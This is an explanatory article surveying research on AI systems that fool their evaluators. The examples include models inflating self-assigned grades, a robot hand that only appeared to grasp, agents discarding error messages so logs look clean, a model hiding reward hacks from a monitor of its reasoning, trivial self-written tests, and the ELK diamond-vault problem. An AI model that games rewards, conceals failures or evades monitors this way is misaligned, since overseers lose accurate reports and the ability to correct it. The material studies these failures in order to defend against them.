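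The 0.55 is hard to interpret because "accuracy" on summarization is a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores well below 1, so a model that gives it a high grade is not necessarily overconfident. But both conditions use the same measure, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.92 is still evidence that the link to reward matters.

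Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on summarization because the task is ambiguous. Another, simpler reason is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that labels 80 percent of reviews correctly can inflate by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. The smaller figure for sentiment therefore doesn't show that the models were less prone to inflating their grades on that task.

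### What the inflated grades show about goals

The training method was REINFORCE, the simple kind of update in which the model never reads its reward. With a running average $b$ of recent rewards subtracted, the Selfgrade update for a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(g - b)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big].$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.7. If the model gives a correct answer and grades it 0.6, the update makes both the answer and the grade less likely. If it gives a wrong answer and grades it 0.9, the update makes both more likely. Grades rise because the update makes high grades more likely, whether or not the model represents reward.

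This update does not depend on the true quality of the answer. A good summary graded 1 and a nonsensical one graded 1 earn the same reward, so the lemma predicts inflated grades but not bad answers. The grade is the only source of reward in Selfgrade, so Mistral's 0.75 on arithmetic probably reflects skill it already had, or a tendency to give correct answers higher grades. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up.

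The result could reflect a habit of writing high numbers, a goal of getting high grades, or a goal of getting reward. One way to tell these apart is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

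Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. The researchers trained the beliefs into the weights instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model might take such a statement as a sign that it was being tested.

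Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably by making honesty more prominent, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone. That gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. It shows that training can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, a possibility that Turner's objection left open. The gap does not show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also does not show what Llama wanted, because the o3 run did not use the model's own grades as its reward.

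Training a model to cheat seems to make it more likely to follow its grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

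### Answers that win over the judge

In Selfgrade, the training reinforces the grade directly. Other methods use the model's verdict on a finished answer as the reward but reinforce only the answer, so the model has to improve the verdict through what it writes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward for each solution rose with the probability that the same model gave to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers.

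When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the evaluator the true answers to 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, but averaging the verdicts of four models did not.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar failure without the early success. Qwen3 models judged their own GSM8K answers and learned to prefer the kind they had accepted. For the 4-billion-weight model, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Rewarding correct answers instead produced no such inflation. Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, and saw significant inflation in three of five runs.

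Accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed the models' written reasoning to leave room for a large gap between verdicts and truth. When the models could reason before answering, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points. The suppression probably also explains why these models stayed near 20 percent on problems where Rentschler and Roberts's model reached 90 percent. Even the run that rewarded correct answers gained only 3 percentage points.

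The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer but no answer key, so it could not observe correctness directly. It could have inferred it, since the same 4-billion-weight model solved 93 percent of the problems when it could not see the proposed answer. When the judge was shown that answer and told to recompute it, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted only about 1 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The proposed answer was visible in both cases, so the judge's mistake was letting that answer sway its own calculation.

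Basing the reward on verdicts from a judge that first solved the problems independently also prevented the inflation during training. The method needs a judge that can solve the problems. In a programming test, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion weights slightly worse.

### Larger models and outside checks

Africa and Ting caution that their two models are small and that inflating a grade is a very simple form of tampering. A larger model might not respond to the incentive, or might exploit it more subtly. It might also inflate grades that don't affect its reward if it infers that people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

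Larger models tend to favour their own work even without a reward. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that on requirements a program can check, models acting as judges could be more than 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failed output if it was their own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own.

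A model can show this bias without trying to help itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a medical evaluation in which every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, although nobody had told it which model wrote which answer. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect. The judges seem to prefer the kind of answer they would write themselves.

The developers of a large model for mathematical proofs had to deal with this in training. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that when they asked their model to write a proof and assess it, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is the verifier's rating of the written self-analysis,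 the reward for a properly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m.$$

When $m = 1$, a model that writes a worthless proof and grades it as perfect gets 0, but if it grades the proof as a failure, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. In Africa and Ting's Honest condition, by contrast, an inflated grade doesn't lower the model's reward, so training puts no pressure on it to become less overconfident.

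After this training, the proofs the model scored highest also received significantly higher scores from the verifier than its proofs did on average. But the verifier is also a language model, which Shao and colleagues first trained on scores from mathematical experts. By the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure had replaced the experts' labels.

A model's own judgment can also be a minor part of the reward. *StraTA* (2026) bases most of an agent's reward on whether it succeeded and a smaller part on the agent's assessment of its own steps. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of those assessments rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent, as judged independently by GPT-5.5.

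Self-assessment is harder when success depends on things the model can't see. In *S3Gym* (2026), models played games and scored their own moves. Their scores were less reliable when the true reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy than when a move had an immediate, visible result.

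## The robot hand and the hidden error message: when the evaluator sees too little

A model can supply its own reward by grading itself, but more often someone else grades it. A person who watches a video or reads a log can reward only what the video or log shows. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

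### A grasp on a flat image

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the training method, an early form of RLHF. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
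3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to predict the person's choices.

The predictor gives a number $\hat r(o,a)$ to each observation and action. It treats the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\sum \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}}.$$

If people prefer one clip to another nine times in ten, the predictor fits this by giving the preferred clip a total reward about 2.2 higher. The agent then gets more reward for whatever distinguishes that clip.

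OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, includes an animation of the hand. Such behaviour could arise early in training, when the hand moves at random and in some clips happens to pass in front of the object. On a flat image with few clues to depth, this looks more like a grasp than a hand waving off to one side, so people prefer those clips. The predictor raises the reward for such positions, and the agent spends more time in them. Soon all the clips look like grasps, and people have no reason to prefer one in which the hand really holds something. Training is likely to produce the imitation first because it only requires the hand to be in the right place, whereas a real grasp requires contact and closed fingers.

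None of these steps requires the agent to know that a person or a camera exists. OpenAI says such a policy can "trick the evaluators", which fairly describes the effect, but the agent doesn't need to plan to deceive anyone.

More sensors on the robot would not have helped. In the simulated robot tasks, the predictor computes reward from the agent's observations, such as the height of a backflipping robot, not from the video. If the hand worked the same way, the predictor may well have had enough information to distinguish a real grasp from a false one. But it was learning to predict the choices of people who couldn't tell them apart, so to predict accurately it had to give both the same reward.

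More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped either. Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Random errors average out as answers accumulate, but everyone who watches through the same camera makes the same mistake about depth. To choose which clips to show, the method trains several predictors and looks for pairs on which their predictions differ. Predictors trained on the same mistaken answers would probably make similar predictions about the false grasp.

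Fresh feedback does correct a different kind of error. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of what earned points. A person who sees such a rally can rate it lower, and the predictor improves, but more feedback doesn't correct the false grasp, because a person who sees it mistakes it for a real one and rates it higher.

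OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning algorithm. It added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. The hand had not interfered with the camera, which still recorded what was in front of it, so the false grasp is more like the cleaning robot pushing dirt out of view than the robot covering its lens.

### Blocking the camera first

An agent can also worsen the evaluator's view in one step and exploit this several steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind study this problem and present a training method meant to prevent it. They use a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox, which they adapted from a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong.

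In most of their experiments, a four-by-four grid contains an agent, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push exactly one box into the hole, and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first.

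Two reward functions describe the situation:

- The observed reward, on which the agent trains, is +1 for every box that goes into the hole.
- The ideal reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. The agent never receives it.

Each step also subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 16. The honest agent receives an observed reward of 0.94, and the agent that blocks the camera receives 1.84. Under the ideal reward, with the same deduction per step, the honest agent would still receive 0.94, but the other would receive −0.16.

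In Camera Dropbox, the camera is there to stop the agent after the first box, so blocking it gives the agent time to put more boxes in the hole. The reward program counts every box that goes in, whether or not the camera sees it. The pictures in the game with rocks and diamonds, by contrast, only made it look as if the agent had succeeded.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a reason to block the camera because training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. In state $s_i$ it learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

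$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where the sum covers all later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the sum and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

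In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by computing the best policy for the ideal reward and using its expected future score as the approval. Suppose the agent is five steps from pushing in its first box. A step in the right direction incurs a 0.01 penalty and leads to a position worth 0.96, for a total of 0.95. A step in the wrong direction incurs the same penalty but leads to a position worth 0.94, for a total of 0.93. The detour to block the camera consists of steps in the wrong direction. An ordinary agent would take them to earn the point for the second box, but under MONA that later point doesn't influence the earlier steps.

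Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which an agent counted its own future rewards. The fully short-sighted agent did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the number of steps grew. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three translucent boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning the trick. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so they would have to guess conservatively how far ahead it could safely plan.

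A short-sighted agent might avoid the trick only because it never discovers it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, it stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. So MONA changes what training reinforces, as well as what the agent happens to try.

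The quality of the approval matters too. In the example above, the right and wrong steps differ by only 0.02, so a small error in the forecast could reverse the choice. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon let them do it well without blocking the camera. Agents with no approval at all also had to plan further ahead, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very noisy approval.

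MONA helps less when a single action can fool the overseer, because the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good. It also would not have fixed the robot hand problem, since an overseer who mistakes the image for a grasp will approve of every movement towards it. And if the camera is already blocked, the agent still earns a point for pushing in a second box.

### What the short horizon costs

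By design, an agent trained with MONA earns less observed reward than one trained to maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues measured the difference in two tasks for the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based on its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and any other earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

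MONA reached roughly that level. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, with almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The designers had never wanted the model to earn the extra reward that it lost under MONA.

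In the second task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that each test was correct but not that the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

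These results favour MONA because the researchers built both tasks around a flaw in the reward. Where the reward is sound, the short horizon can rule out excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfect, and that it does at least as well as the expert whose forecasts supply the approval. But an overseer of a more capable system would not have perfect forecasts. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward is usually enough.

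One way to improve the forecasts is to let the overseer see how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The hidden signals about nationality came back, because summaries that carried them led to better-scoring decisions. An overseer under MONA has to judge whether a plan seems good, so MONA's results depend on how the overseer judges from incomplete information.

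### What a person infers from a log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI learns from RLHF when the evaluators see only part of what happened. Their opening example is a chatbot that reads web pages its user never sees. The user then rates its answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In their model, the agent sees the full state and the person sees only observations. Let $\vec s$ be the sequence of states that actually occurred, and $G(\vec s)$ the total reward the person would give it if they could see all of it. The person receives a sequence of observations $\vec o$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about which states lie behind it. They then judge the log by the average reward they expect under that belief. When each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the apparent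 reward

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,'),$$

where $\vec O(\vec s)$ is the log that $\vec s$ produces. Two sequences of events with the same log always get the same apparent reward, whatever their true rewards are.

The person can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

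- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better to the person.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true reward.

An agent that overjustifies sacrifices too much to inform its evaluator. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

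They prove that when RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly best to a truly best policy that it does not prefer, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Write $J$ for a policy's true average reward, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent average reward, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for its average over- and underestimation errors. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

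The chosen policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$. So either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

Neither definition requires intent. The robot hand fits the first one because its performance looked better than it was and training selected it for looking good. It fits even though there is no evidence that it had any internal representation of the people watching.

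### Hiding the error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software through a computer terminal while the person sees only a log. In the first case, the agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. It can stop, run the installation normally, or run it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command. Adding that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show when the installation fails.

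If we count from when the drivers are in place, a successful installation is worth 10 points, stopping is worth 0, and a logged failure is worth -5. A hidden failure is worth -6, because the person would object to the concealment if they knew about it. Suppose the installation works half the time.

When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error. If the person considers these equally likely, they value such a log at the average of 0 and −6, which is −3. The three options compare as follows.

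| What the agent does | True average | Average as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −3 |
| Installs, with errors logged | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 2 | 3.5 |

The person would prefer the normal installation if they could see everything, but RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors is rewarded because successes look just as good as before, while each failure now looks like −3 instead of −5. Half the attempts fail and the person overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the average overestimation error is 1.5.

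A more suspicious person can remove the agent's incentive to hide errors. If $p_H$ is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log is silent, they value the silent log at $-6p_H$, so the agent gains by hiding errors as long as $p_H$ is below 5/6, or about 83 percent. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated person's choices, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

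But suspicion also penalises an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so that stopping is the best choice, and the person is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The person then values stopping at −5.4 and hiding errors at about −3.9. Installing normally averages −3.5, both in fact and in the person's estimate. RLHF therefore trains the agent to install normally, even though this usually fails, because a logged failure proves that the agent isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, and it leaves the person 3.5 points worse off on average than stopping would.

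### Logging too much

In the second case, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Here the normal installation logs only errors, so it logs nothing if it succeeds. The agent can also add a `--verbose` flag, which confirms success in a long log that the person would rather not read.

The thresholds and errors that Lang and colleagues give for this case imply that, counting from when Python is in place, a quiet success earns 5 points and a failure loses 1. Their 1-point penalty for the long log reduces a verbose success to 4 points. Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed.

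A silent log now means the agent either installed NumPy quietly or didn't try. The next table shows how the options look to a person who thinks a quiet success is 10 percent likely, and to one who thinks it is 90 percent likely.

| What the agent does | True average | As it looks with 10% trust | As it looks with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
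| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A distrustful person trains the agent to produce the long log, which is overjustification again and lowers the true reward by half a point on average. A trusting person trains the agent to do nothing and take the credit, which is deceptive inflation. This also meets the definition of overjustification, because the person slightly underestimates the agent when it installs quietly but not when it does nothing.

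The switch comes at 30 percent trust, but no level of trust makes the quiet installation the best option. Stopping always produces the silent log, while a quiet installation produces it only half the time and otherwise shows an error. Whatever the silent log seems to be worth, the agent can get it more reliably by stopping. Telling evaluators to be more trusting or more sceptical therefore can't solve this case.

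Both cases are deliberately tiny, and their evaluator is a formula. The model assumes that the person averages over every possibility and chooses according to a fixed statistical rule, which real people do not do. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions generous because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

### Taking the person's beliefs into account

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF assumes that the person making the choices has seen everything. If the learning algorithm instead knew exactly what the person sees and what they infer from it, it could work backwards from their choices to the rewards they would give if they saw the true states. Lang and colleagues show under what conditions this works.

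Let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states into a total for each sequence, and let $B$ be the operation that averages those totals under the person's beliefs. The feedback then narrows the true totals $G$ down to

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. The term $G'$ is any change in the totals that could result from different state rewards and that averages to zero, under the person's beliefs, for every possible log. If the only such change is zero, the feedback settles what the person wants. Otherwise, the person would have made exactly the same choices with different values, and no amount of feedback can tell the two apart.

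In the NumPy case, the ambiguity disappears. From the person's judgements of other logs, the algorithm can learn how bad a failure is without Python and how bad it is after Python is installed. The difference is the value of having Python, which gives the value of stopping once Python is installed. The person can't tell from the silent log whether the agent stopped or quietly succeeded, so their score for it is an average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each is. If the algorithm knows that the person gives quiet success a 10 percent chance, and works out that they score the silent log 0.5 points above the true value of stopping, then a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

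The ambiguity remains in the CUDA case. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person considers them equally likely, values of 0 for a success with logging and 20 for a success without it fit the feedback as well as the true values of 10 and 10. An algorithm that chose 0 and 20, and got everything else right, would calculate an expected −2.5 points for installing normally and 7 for hiding errors. It would therefore teach the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the person's beliefs.

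Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in four settings, two for each case. Standard RLHF chose a worse policy in all four. Learning that took the person's beliefs into account found the best policy in three. It failed in a CUDA setting with the ambiguity described above. The other CUDA setting was also ambiguous, and they attributed the success there to luck.

Applying this outside a toy example requires knowing what each evaluator believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of an evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But people do not hold beliefs about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them.

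Knowing the agent well enough can in principle make up for missing observations. Someone who knew the agent's policy exactly and could calculate its consequences would judge it correctly on average without reading any logs, but nobody knows a large model that well. The alternatives are to show evaluators more in at least some cases, as OpenAI did by adding white lines to help people judge depth, or to ask the agent what happened, which raises the separate problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

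### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an evaluator more to examine than the answer alone. If a model writes that it will pass the tests by copying in the expected outputs, anyone who reads the reasoning can spot the shortcut. But the reasoning is also part of the model's output, so training can change it just as it changes the answer.

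*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by solving the problem properly or by taking the shortcut without writing about it, much as the terminal agent could avoid a logged failure by discarding the error message.

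*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) fell by 61 percent, while solution features associated with it rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

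If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 in its reasoning and about 80 of the final 126, so the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working.

The rise in silent hacks could have had another cause. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summaries and conveyed it through their tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the penalty can't fully explain the concealment in that task.

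Google had a better comparison, a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in wording. The comparison is less direct evidence about the rise in hack-like solutions, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at earning reward. The run was also small and did not contribute to any released model.

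Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under this policy, the grading has less information and cannot penalise a shortcut that only the reasoning reveals, but the reasoning stays more useful to people and programs that monitor the model without setting its reward.

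## The diamond in the vault: asking for facts no sensor shows

An evaluator who can't see what happened could ask the AI system, which may have worked it out. The answer helps only if it reflects what the system has worked out, and training the system to answer that way is hard when nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a diamond in a vault.

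### A vault with a camera

The vault has too many anti-robbery devices for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is a model called the predictor, which uses the camera's recent images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. Another model, trained on people's judgements, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a person, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best score.

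People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they judge them by the video alone. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing copy can therefore score as well as one that keeps the thief out. Deceptive inflation in the terminal logs came from the same gap in what the evaluator could see, but here the AI may contain the missing fact. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will keep showing a diamond, its computation probably represents the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

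More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on these sensors, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. They also think something has already gone wrong if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

The predictor may have learned only that the camera nearly always shows a diamond, in which case it has no information about the tampering to report. Christiano and colleagues therefore count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information to know that it is wrong.

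### Two reporters with the same marks

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

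| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief stays out | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect copy | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the top two rows reliably, so they train the reporter on those cases. Both reporters answer all of them correctly. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the search procedure will favour the perfect copy just as before, and the reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

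Mistaken labels make this worse. If people label 1,000 cases and the video fools them in 10, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside to show that the problem remains even when every label is correct.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats it as plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. But it seeks a method that works in the worst case, out of concern that one that works for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving little time to find another.

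### Better labels and better simulators

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter.

One proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Say the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while an observer thinks of only three others, checks them and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right. The second reporter still fails when the AI exploits a flaw that depends on physics no person understands.

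The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach people the physics. The breaker answers that ordinary training may pick up knowledge with less computation than any process that has to explain it to people. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. With a similar computing budget, the assistants might then leave some of the predictor's knowledge unexplained, and the AI could use that knowledge to tamper.

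The builder can also suggest that a computer search for the model of the world that best predicts the videos, and that people use that model to label the cases. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". A person could use it to predict every image and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

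The rules favour the breaker, who needs only one conceivable failure to win. The game therefore shows that these strategies are not guaranteed to work, but not how often they would fail.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from a contest for further ideas that targets the human simulator's weakness. If two worlds look identical on camera, but one has a safe diamond and the other has a hacked camera, the human simulator must give the same answers in both. The direct translator can give different answers, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter's answers could also differ because they depend on some other hidden fact, such as the voltage on a wire.

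### What people's values refer to

An ontology mismatch is one form of what John Wentworth called *The Pointers Problem* in a 2020 essay. People value things that are latent variables in their picture of the world. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. Whether that hope comes true doesn't depend on anything the hopeful person will observe, so a goal stated in terms of their observations leaves it out.

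Wentworth models a person as choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid o, a\big],$$

where $o$ is what the person has observed and $X$ stands for the things in their picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person can only ever calculate this expected value, but what they want is for $u(X)$ itself to be high. An AI that tries to raise the person's estimate can do so by improving the world or by making the estimate wrong.

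In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but none of its pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead would help only if they could foresee each action's consequences.

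Telling the AI to care about $X$ itself is hard because $X$ is defined in the person's model of the world, and the AI has a different model. The AI could adopt the person's model, but it would then adopt the person's mistakes too. Otherwise, it has to find out which parts of its own model, if any, correspond to $X$. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, when an accurate model of the world probably contains nothing that matches. He is more hopeful about trees, since they form a recurring pattern that would be useful to represent in almost any good model.

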